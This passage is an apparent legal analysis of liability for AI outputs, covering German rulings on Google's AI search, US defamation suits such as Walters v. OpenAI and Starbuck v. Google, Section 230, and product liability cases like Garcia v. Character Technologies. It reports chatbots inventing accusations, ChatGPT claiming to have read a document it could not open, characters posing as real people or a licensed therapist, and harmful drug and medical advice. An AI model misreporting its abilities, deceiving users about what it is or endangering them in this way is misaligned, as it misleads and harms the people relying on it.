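Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that AI summaries come from the user's question and outside sources, and that treating each one as the provider's statement would encourage providers to block too much. This concern is serious for information people want, such as a comparison of perfumes, but less so for an accusation that no source supports, because readers lose nothing if Google removes it.

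### Whether Munich and Berlin conflict

The two results are compatible. If the Munich judges had heard the perfume case, they could have called the AI texts Google's own statements and still rejected the claim, because Google was not advertising perfume. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that the Berlin texts largely matched the ordinary search results. The perfume company objected to the use of its brand names and to the comparison with imitations, so its case did not depend on the AI having invented anything.

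It is harder to say how the Berlin judges would have decided the publishers' case. Given their view of how users understand AI texts, they might have treated Google as only an indirect interferer. Google had received two complaints, so the outcome would then have depended on whether the false connection with the other companies was obvious. The Berlin judgment does not settle whether Google is liable for failing to act after a complaint, because the perfume company expressly declined to argue that it was.

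The courts disagreed about the product itself. LG München I thought readers take an overview as a complete answer, while LG Berlin II thought they see it as a summary of other websites. The Munich judges relied on Google's influence over the algorithms, but the Berlin judges found that Google had no decisive influence on the content. Different statutes do not explain these disagreements, and a higher court will have to resolve them.

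SKW Schwarz suggests that, under these decisions, a court is more likely to treat an AI text as the provider's own statement the further the text moves beyond its sources and the more it evaluates and advises. That is a sensible guide to future cases, but neither decision fits it exactly. The Munich judges extended Google's responsibility to complaints that may have come from real customers. The Berlin judges said users would see the text as a mere summary even if the AI did not expressly refer to the source text.

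The case for direct liability is clearest when the AI has invented the claim. Suppose a local newspaper accuses a publisher of running a subscription trap. If an overview reports that the newspaper made the accusation and links to the article, Google looks like an intermediary, and the publisher can sue the newspaper. If the overview states the accusation as fact, Google has arguably adopted it as its own, though the newspaper remains liable too. If no newspaper or other website has ever made the accusation, Google is not passing on anyone else's content, and it is hard to see who else could be responsible.

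### Earlier decisions in Kiel, Frankfurt and Hamburg

A German court had already rejected the autonomy argument two years before the Hamm judgment. In February 2024 the Regional Court of Kiel ruled on an online service whose software turned notices from public registers into company profiles. The software had assigned a notice to the wrong company and reported that this company was about to be deleted from the register for lack of assets. The operator said that the process was fully automated, but the court held it liable as a direct interferer because it had chosen to publish profiles in this way. The case did not involve a language model, and the operator could have traced the error to a particular mismatch.

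In September 2025 the Regional Court of Frankfurt heard a surgeon's complaint about an AI Overview. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the court was willing to treat false AI texts as a possible obstruction of competition under antitrust law. The surgeon lost because, as PPC Land notes, the court concluded that the overview was not false. A clumsy or incomplete summary is therefore not enough for such a claim.

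Later that month the Regional Court of Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Grok had posted on X that Campact, a German campaigning association, received public money, although it is funded by donations. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement by publishing it on Grok's account. The statement was easier to attribute to the company than in a search case, because Grok posts under its own name and does not present its answers as a list of other people's pages.

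Vetrugno sees the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Munich and Hamm decisions as converging on the same principle despite their different legal grounds. That describes the cases on attribution fairly well, but it leaves out Berlin. Google won the Frankfurt case, and the court's acceptance of liability in principle did not affect the result.

### The Aachen order and Google's appeal

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a professor of medicine who obtained an interim order from the Regional Court of Aachen on September 24, 2026. He had been a chief physician at a university hospital until the end of June. Anyone who searched for his name with the German word for a suspension from work could read in Google's AI Mode that his employer had suspended him, that he had a criminal conviction and that he was involved in several employment lawsuits. These statements concerned another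 former professor.

On August 28, the day he learned of the text, he asked Google to delete it, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning letter on September 15 did not change Google's position, and searches with other terms produced similar texts. The court banned all three versions he had complained about. It adopted the Munich reasoning that an AI search produces new statements of its own, and extended that reasoning from AI Overviews to AI Mode.

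The court added that Google could easily have discovered the mistake by putting the professor's objections to its own AI. That is a poor way to check a fact, because language models often agree with an objection whether or not it is correct, and someone who really had been convicted could object too. Comparing the answer with its sources, as LG München I suggested, would be safer. In this case the judges knew that the criminal proceedings had been against someone else.

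The Aachen court relied on Google's knowledge of the error as well as its role as provider. Like the Munich judgment, its order therefore leaves some doubt about whether a company is liable if it corrects a false answer as soon as it receives the first complaint. Pfitzer advises people in the professor's position to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time, since the next search may produce a different answer. Acting quickly also matters, because a court may refuse an interim order to someone who has waited too long; the professor obtained his within four weeks.

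Google announced on June 12, 2026, that it would appeal against the Munich judgment, which it described as concerning "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No decision on the appeal was known by early December. The appeal goes to the Higher Regional Court of Munich, whose decision cannot be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice because these are interim proceedings. Vetrugno expects the Federal Court to take up the subject in the Hamm case, but that case concerns unfair competition, which a different panel of the court handles. Before the Federal Court could rule on AI Overviews and personality rights, the publishers and Google would have to fight the case again in full proceedings.

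## Defamation claims in the United States

The two Munich publishers obtained an order against Google without proving that anyone there had been careless. In the United States, a claimant seeking damages for defamation normally has to prove fault, which depends on what people at the company knew or what precautions they neglected. The argument that no human decided on the false sentence did not help the Hamm clinic, but it is much more useful to an American company. It can accept that the words are its own and still argue that nobody there knew they were false or could reasonably have prevented them.

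### What the claimant must prove

The rules vary by state, but a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant made and published a false statement of fact that would damage the claimant's reputation, that the defendant was at fault, and that the claimant suffered harm. In defamation law, publishing a statement only means communicating it to at least one other person. Some states presume harm from especially serious accusations, such as a claim that someone committed a crime.

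The degree of fault that must be proved depends on the claimant. A private person usually has to prove negligence. A public figure, such as a politician or a famous broadcaster, has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ill will is not required. The Supreme Court derived this rule from the First Amendment in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Actual malice must also be proved by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

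### Mark Walters and the invented lawsuit

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the only American defamation case over a chatbot's statement known to have reached a judgment on the evidence. Mark Walters hosts two national radio programmes on gun rights. On May 3, 2023, his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist, wanted a summary of a lawsuit the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had already seen its press release about the lawsuit.

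OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the chat logs and Riehl's testimony. He first pasted passages from the lawsuit into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and pasted only a link, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. When he entered the link again, ChatGPT described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. He asked whether it could read the document, and it said yes and named Walters as the defendant. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the real lawsuit did not involve him.

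Riehl had seen several warnings. He had accepted OpenAI's terms of use, which told users to check the accuracy of the output, and a notice at login warned of incorrect information. A line below the text box added that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". ChatGPT's output during the conversation also included a statement that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit was filed.

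Riehl searched online for accusations against Walters and found none. The case number that ChatGPT had given belonged to a different case, and the head of the foundation told him the story was made up. Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters entered the same prompts, but ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

### OpenAI's view of who is responsible

OpenAI first argued that the user, not the company, was responsible for the output. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) describes ChatGPT as a tool for drafting text. It adds that the user owns the result and that its terms of use make users "take ultimate responsibility for the content being published". OpenAI concluded that showing the draft to Riehl was not publication. In a parenthesis, it also questioned whether software "makes" statements at all. Knowing Machines' *Walters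 v. OpenAI* (2024) quotes the company's description of ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool".

The judge denied the motion in January 2024. Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) is one page long and gives no reasons, so it carries little weight as precedent on publication. OpenAI did not raise publication as a separate ground when it asked for judgment later that year.

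The argument was weak on these facts. The clause about ultimate responsibility covered users who publish what ChatGPT has written, but Riehl neither published the accusation nor suggested it. A contract between OpenAI and a user also cannot take away the rights of a third party the chatbot describes. The argument would be stronger if a user had asked for an invented scandal about a neighbour and posted it online, because the user would then be the obvious person to sue.

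Terms of use can still keep a claimant who uses the product out of court. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, a man complained that Microsoft's AI search had confused him with a convicted terrorist. In 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms, so it never ruled on the defamation claim.

### Why Walters lost

On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute. She gave three grounds, each sufficient by itself. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length.

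She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as stating "actual facts" about Walters, because such a reader would have known about the warnings, ChatGPT's 2021 cutoff and its tendency to produce false statements. According to the ABA Journal, an expert for OpenAI also testified that the output contained contradictions and other red flags. The judge added that Riehl himself had not believed the accusation.

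Riehl may have been less certain than this suggests. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its brief that he testified that he had suspected, at one point, that ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. He then went looking for it. The judge thought a reasonable user would not have accepted the output as fact without trying to verify it, but journalists also verify what human sources tell them, and a source who falsely tells a reporter that someone embezzled money has still made a statement of fact.

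AEI, an American think tank, compares OpenAI's argument to a magazine's defence of its obscene parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, which was too plainly a joke for readers to take as fact. AEI notes that OpenAI was in effect asking courts to treat ChatGPT's answers as fiction. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters replied that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool and that users expect such a tool to give them facts. Walters has the better argument here, since people who ask for a summary of a lawsuit are not looking for a parody. The ruling is easier to defend if it covers only readers who, like Riehl, already have the real document.

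Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. The judge answered that holding OpenAI liable on that basis would be strict liability, not negligence. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations, and Walters did not call an expert to contradict him.

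Walters was also a public figure, so he had to show actual malice, not just negligence. His claim failed on that point because, according to the order as quoted by AEI, there was no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the output would probably be false.

Walters had testified that he was not claiming to have suffered any harm. According to OpenAI's brief, he had told a friend that the lawsuit had brought him "massive publicity". Georgia law barred punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. He could not rely on presumed damages either, since these required actual malice where the statement concerned a public issue.

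Eric Goldman's blog warns against drawing too many lessons from such a weak claim. It also notes that the judge measured OpenAI's care against an industry standard that OpenAI largely sets. A smaller company might find that standard harder to meet. The decision comes from a county-level trial court, so it binds no other court.

The evidence would be very different if an employer had asked ChatGPT about a job applicant, believed a false answer that the applicant had embezzled money, and hired someone else. The employer would have had no court document to check the answer against, and the applicant would have lost a salary. As a private person, the applicant would normally need to prove only negligence, so the case would depend mostly on expert evidence about OpenAI's precautions.

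### Robby Starbuck's 22 statements

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck, whose case involved more readers and earlier complaints, got further in Delaware. He sued Google for $15 million in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026).

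Starbuck listed 22 outputs from Google's AI products, dated August 14 to October 17, 2025. They included claims that he had faced accusations of raping a minor, had abused an ex-wife who does not exist and had shot a man in the leg. Four placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Google did not argue that any of these claims were true. Starbuck also alleged that the AI had invented sources for its claims.

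Starbuck is seeking damages for the 22 outputs from 2025. The judge treated the older complaints about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, only as possible evidence of what Google knew. Google, however, said publicly that the lawsuit mostly concerned mistakes by Bard that it had addressed in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) likewise says the ruling could make Google liable for Bard's claims, including one linking Starbuck to a white supremacist.

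Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not have to decide whose statements the outputs were. She considered Google's arguments about publication, actual malice and damages.

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication because he had not identified anyone who received the statements. He had alleged that his children and colleagues saw them and that two strangers had approached him. One of them asked about the assault accusations, and the other believed he had taken part in the riot. He also alleged that Google's AI had generated text admitting that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge held that he did not need to name the recipients yet.

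Like OpenAI, Google also relied on the warnings that accompany its AI. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss works mainly from the complaint, and Starbuck's did not mention any warnings. Adams pointed out that the Georgia judge had ruled after the parties gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew. She added that Delaware law, unlike the law applied in *Walters*, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

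On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applied and that it does not presume harm. The judge found Starbuck's alleged emotional distress sufficient under either state's law. Starbuck had described death threats and his fear that somebody might attack his family because of the false accusations.

The judge's ruling on actual malice depended heavily on Delaware's low standard for complaints. A claim can go ahead if success is reasonably conceivable, which she described as closer to possible than probable. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, so the same complaint might have failed there. Starbuck still has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and no later ruling was known by early December 2026.

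Starbuck's earlier lawsuit against Meta set no precedent. The parties settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

### Whether a chatbot's confession is evidence

Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had itself admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics the company's executives disagreed with. If true, this would be direct evidence of actual malice.

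Google objected that Starbuck could not call the AI a constant source of falsehoods about him and then rely on its statements against Google. It also suggested that someone had manipulated the AI into producing the admission. The judge said she could not assume, against Starbuck, that all of the AI's statements were false. With no evidence yet about the AI's capabilities, she thought it possible that it could examine its own programming and had described it correctly. She called the theory "sensational" but allowed it to proceed.

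The technical objection is stronger than Google's point about consistency. A human liar who confesses may be telling the truth because he knows what he did. A language model writes about itself the way it writes about anything else, by generating likely continuations of the conversation. It does not normally have access to its developers' discussions, their motives or other people's chats. Someone who asks it why it is biased may therefore get a fluent account of a bias that nobody designed. Exact figures such as 2,843,917 don't make the account more reliable, because a model can make up a precise number as easily as a round one.

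After ChatGPT invented the lawsuit against Walters, Riehl asked it why its answer did not match the document. It replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters, although it had no more information about the document than when it first described it.

Even if the chatbot's words are treated as Google's own, the admission may be false, since a company can make false statements about itself. But it should be possible to check the admission against Google's records. Its logs may show how many people received the statements, and its engineers can testify about how they trained the system. If the records confirm the admission, they will be much better evidence than the chatbot's words, and if they contradict it, the admission is worthless. The admission is therefore mainly useful for helping Starbuck get far enough in the case to see the records.

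### Wolf River Electric's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger claim to financial harm than Walters or Starbuck. Its sales staff noticed cancellations late in 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had cancelled after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025.

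Wolf River claimed more than $24 million in damages in a letter to Google, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). Press reports have put the total claim at $110 million or more. Wolf River will have to show that the AI text caused its losses, because customers also cancel solar contracts when prices or interest rates change. It can normally recover lost profit rather than lost sales. If it lost a $30,000 contract because of the false statement, and the work would have cost $24,000, its loss is $6,000.

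The letter also affected which court would hear the case. Google wanted to move it to federal court, which large companies generally prefer (Reason, 2026). It could do so only within a limited time after learning that the case qualified. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that Google had learned this from the letter and then waited too long. He sent the case back to state court, and no ruling on the defamation claim was known by early December.

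Wolf River can point to customers who believed the statement, so a defence based on disbelief, like Riehl's in *Walters*, would not apply. It also has a good argument that it is a private company and so needs to prove only negligence. A win would matter more to other claimants than *Walters* or the preliminary ruling in *Starbuck*. No American court is yet known to have held an AI company liable for defamation over a hallucination.

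### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Someone defamed in a restaurant review can therefore sue the reviewer but usually not the review website, even if the website has ignored complaints.

The immunity depends on who created the content. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a chatbot invents an accusation, no other website or person has supplied it, so the company running the chatbot seems at least partly responsible. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-host discuss why the immunity does not cover AI-generated text.

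A company could answer that its model only rearranges training texts and the user's question, all of which come from others. There is some precedent for protecting automatic rearrangement. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search excerpt ran together two neighbouring entries in a list of court cases, so that a man's name appeared next to an offence against a child. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, even though only the excerpt gave the misleading impression.

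*O'Kroley* is the best precedent for an AI company, but it does not cover invented statements, because Google had only shortened a page without adding words to it. ChatGPT invented an entire lawsuit. If that counted as rearranging training data, almost any author would be a mere intermediary, since people also learn from what others have written. The immunity is more plausible if an AI answer quotes a website's accusation word for word and attributes it to the website. In the Wolf River case, it would therefore matter whether any page had said that the attorney general had sued Wolf River, or whether Google's AI had made the connection.

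The courts have said little about whether Section 230 gives companies immunity from these claims. Neither the *Walters* ruling nor the *Starbuck* ruling was based on it. OpenAI's 2024 brief does not list the statute among its authorities, and the Delaware opinion does not discuss it. Defendants with a strong claim to immunity usually raise it early because it could end the case before they have to hand over documents, but the companies have not necessarily conceded the point.

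During a 2023 Supreme Court oral argument about recommendation algorithms, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content because it goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written. The court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a platform's recommendations of users' videos could be its own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. By that reasoning, a new accusation written by a company's chatbot should more easily count as the company's own speech. But other appeals courts have taken a broader view of the immunity for recommendations.

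### Proving fault when no human wrote the sentence

In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that it could have discovered from articles in its own files. The Supreme Court held that having the articles did not mean the newspaper knew the advertisement was false. The claimant had to prove what the people responsible for publishing it knew. Similarly, an AI company does not know everything in its training data, so a claimant cannot prove actual malice just by finding the correct information there.

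A complaint to the company is the most obvious way to prove that it knew a statement was false. Courts are cautious about using a complaint made after a newspaper has published a story, because the test is what the newspaper knew when it published. But a chatbot makes a new statement every time it answers, so once someone has told the company that an accusation is false, its staff have that information before the next answer.

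Starbuck had complained publicly about Bard in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee who corresponded with him wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. His lawyers also rely on two letters that Google's legal department received on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. Google argued that he had not disclosed their contents and that legal staff do not control the AI. Adams held that the letters might have identified the same statements and reached the people responsible, which was enough at that stage.

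This will be harder to show at trial because the AI kept accusing Starbuck of different things. A letter saying that he was not at the Capitol riot would be good evidence about later answers that placed him there, but Google could not have learned from it that its AI would invent a shooting in October. Starbuck can argue that, after enough complaints, anybody at Google should have distrusted everything its AI wrote about him. This is a reasonable argument for negligence, but actual malice requires that someone responsible knew the statements were false or seriously doubted they were true.

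A complaint is therefore most useful if it quotes the false statement, gives the date and the question that was asked, and explains how the company can verify the error. The company then needs a practical way to respond. Blocking every answer about a person prevents false accusations but also removes accurate information. OpenAI raised this problem when noyb's first complainant wanted the company to correct his date of birth.

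A company's knowledge of its general error rate is weaker evidence that it knew a particular statement was false. If a company knows that one in 10,000 answers about people contains a false accusation, it knows that some people will be falsely accused, but not that a particular answer about Walters is false. Similarly, a newspaper knows that it will print some errors this year, but not which ones. The error rate is more relevant to negligence, especially if the company's tests showed that one kind of request caused far more errors and an inexpensive fix was available.

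Walters might have made such an argument about ChatGPT's response to the link. The version Riehl used could not open web pages. It told him so at first, but then claimed to have read the document. An expert might have testified that a reasonable developer would have tested what happened when users asked again, and would have stopped the model from summarising pages it could not open. OpenAI might have answered that this was not feasible in 2023. Because that dispute would have been about a specific precaution, it would have avoided the judge's objection that Walters was asking for strict liability.

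Design decisions can also be evidence of a company's state of mind. An internal message in which an engineer proposed making the AI hostile to conservatives would be strong evidence for Starbuck. The invented sources are weaker evidence than the judge suggested. She relied on earlier cases in which courts had inferred malice from fabrication. That inference is sound for a human reporter, who cannot invent a source without knowing it, but a language model can produce a false citation without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. The citations would be stronger evidence of Google's state of mind if its staff had seen the problem in tests and released the product without trying to correct it.

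## Product liability: when a false or harmful answer counts as a defect

The judge in Mark Walters's case would not hold OpenAI strictly liable for what ChatGPT invented, but strict liability is the usual rule in product liability. Someone who falls from a collapsing ladder has to show that the ladder was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Families and users have brought product liability claims against several American chatbot companies, mostly over suicides, violence and medical harm. In the European Union, new rules that treat software as a product take effect on December 9, 2026. Neither the American lawsuits nor the EU rules do much for a customer who has only lost money.

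### What makes a chatbot defective

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes a manufacturing defect as a departure from the normal production process that affects one item or batch. For example, if a company designs its chatbot with a safety filter but an engineer leaves the filter off on one server, the chatbot on that server has a manufacturing defect. An ordinary hallucination does not fit this description, because the model is working as its developer built it and every copy could produce the same false sentence.

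Many American courts use the consumer-expectation test to identify design defects, which affect every copy of a product. Under this test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test helps claimants who cannot explain how a language model works. But the more people learn that chatbots make mistakes, the less safety an ordinary consumer can claim to have expected. California also limits the test to products that people can judge from everyday experience, and a chatbot company will probably argue that a language model is too complex for that.

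The alternative is the risk-utility test, under which a design's defectiveness depends on how its dangers compare with its benefits and whether the company could have used a safer design. In many states the claimant must identify that safer design. In California, once the claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The test resembles negligence but applies to the product rather than the company's conduct, so a company that tested its chatbot diligently can still lose if a clearly safer design was available.

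A well-designed product can also be defective if its maker did not adequately warn users of a risk they would not recognise. The claimant must then show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury.

### The risk-utility test applied to advice about drugs

Samuel Nelson, a college student, died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about drugs, and his family sued OpenAI on May 12, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the complaint alleges that on the day of the overdose the chatbot "actively recommended" mixing the sedative Xanax with kratom, a herbal supplement with opioid-like effects. ABC15 reports that the family says ChatGPT did not warn him the combination could be fatal.

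One possible fix is a separate program that recognises questions about combining drugs, looks up the combination in a database of known interactions and replaces a dangerous recommendation with a warning. To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose a chatbot without this check contributes to 40 serious injuries a year, each causing $1 million in harm, and the check would prevent 30 of them. The check costs $4 million a year to run and blocks harmless answers worth $1 million to users. It would avoid $30 million of harm at a cost of $5 million, so the chatbot would be defective without it. If the check prevented only three injuries, it would cost more than it saved, and the claimant would need to propose a better fix.

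Juries rarely calculate this precisely, and the company can dispute every figure. It can also argue that the fix was not feasible at the time. The Raines can answer with their allegation, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, although a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than hints at suicide spread over several months.

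In *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written for defendants, the law firm Arnold & Porter lists the need to show a feasible alternative design, injury and causation among the traditional limits on these claims. A claimant who complains only that a chatbot hallucinated cannot point to a safer design, because no company sells a language model that never hallucinates. The claim is stronger if it identifies a narrower fault that a specific change would have corrected.

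### Product, service or speech

A judge may never reach these tests if the chatbot is not a product. The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property, but also includes other things, such as electricity, that are distributed and used in a similar way. A company can argue that its chatbot is a service, as the Hangzhou court held, or that its answers are speech.

The best precedent for chatbot companies is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable because the information in the book was not a product. But the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which earlier judges had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to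 produce the result it was designed to produce. Both sides in a chatbot case can cite the decision, because a chatbot's answer about mushrooms reads like the encyclopedia, but software generates it in response to one person's question.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the leading American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he became addicted and withdrawn, and he took his own life in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of these characters. False statements were a smaller part of the case. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people,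 and that her son had talked to one presented as a licensed therapist.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She allowed the claims for strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment, as well as a claim based on a Florida statute against exposing children to sexual conduct online. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia had not been present and the alleged conduct had not targeted her.

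Conway followed a Florida court that treated Lyft's app as a product in 2022. The plaintiff in that case said the app had distracted the driver who hit him, so his complaint was about the app's design, not any idea it expressed. Conway held that Character.AI was also a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The characters' remarks about sex and suicide were content, but the alleged design defects included missing age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content.

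She added that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects. That makes the distinction less clear, because everything a chatbot says results from its design, and a claimant could describe almost any false answer as a failure to build a more accurate chatbot. The distinction works best when the claimant can explain the defect without quoting the answer, as with a missing age check. The missing drug check is a borderline case because it concerns only certain subjects, but the claimant can describe it without objecting to the wording of a particular answer.

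In the ruling on deceptive practices, the judge found it enough for Garcia to allege that her son had believed the characters were real. But the judge noted that she had never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist character was licensed.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit, because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games without explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech. Conway left the question open, so Scenarica's *The Warning Label* goes too far when it describes the ruling as a finding that the output lacked the human intent the First Amendment requires.

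FIRE, an American free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism is reasonable, because people read chatbot answers for the ideas in them, and an order barring certain answers would affect every user. But protecting the output as speech would not necessarily defeat the lawsuit. A requirement to check users' ages does not depend on what the characters write, and defamation law already imposes liability for speech.

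The judge also kept Google in the case as the alleged maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the finished product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and computing services without which the app could not have existed. Character.AI's use of technology similar to Google's would not have been enough on its own. This could let an injured user sue a model's supplier, which is difficult in a claim for negligent misrepresentation.

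In July 2025 Judge Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early (George Mason University, 2026). The parties settled in January 2026, before any trial or appeal, so no court has decided whether Character.AI was in fact defective.

### Other American rulings and lawsuits

The law firm Morrison Foerster published its account of *Garcia* under the title *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one trial judge's preliminary ruling, but other judges had taken a similar approach to social media. According to DLA Piper (2024), a federal judge in California rejected the platforms' "all or nothing" argument that they were not products in November 2023 and examined their features separately. A state judge in Los Angeles hearing related lawsuits held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to proceed.

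This disagreement explains why claimants plead the same fault twice. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims can continue even if a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service.

Companies have defeated product liability claims that were vague or really about content. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), a federal judge in California dismissed parents' product claims against TikTok and YouTube because the parents had not clearly identified the product or its defect, and because product liability did not cover the platforms' content moderation, according to the law firm Dechert.

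The chatbot cases have mostly not got far enough to test the theory:

| Case | Alleged harm | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Most claims survived in May 2025, then settled |
| Twelve California cases against OpenAI, including *Raine* | Suicides and mental health crises | Coordinated before one court, February 2026 |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Man killed his mother and himself | Judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, April 2026 |
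| *Nelson* family against OpenAI | Fatal overdose after drug advice | Filed May 2026 |
| Father against Google | Son's suicide | Google asked for dismissal, May 2026 |
| *Winters v. OpenAI* | Embolism after medical advice | Filed July 2026 |
| Three Florida cases against OpenAI | Mass shooting | OpenAI asked for dismissal, October 2026 |

The order in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) decides only that the California cases should be handled together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge also paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The *Lyons* ruling was also procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI wanted the federal court to defer to a similar state case, and the judge accused the company of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law", according to Courthouse News.

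OpenAI and Google still dispute that product liability applies to their chatbots. In the California cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In the Florida cases, which arose from a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Google's argument is weak when the claim is about a missing safeguard, because the safeguard is missing from every conversation, however much the answers vary.

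Scott Winters's lawsuit is the closest to a dispute about a false answer. Winters, a former pastor, asked ChatGPT for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to Quartz (2026), he alleges that it told him to rest in a recliner and that he would need to see a professional only after eight to ten more episodes. He then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the lawsuit as reportedly the first over a general chatbot's medical advice, although the Nelson family had made a similar complaint two months earlier.

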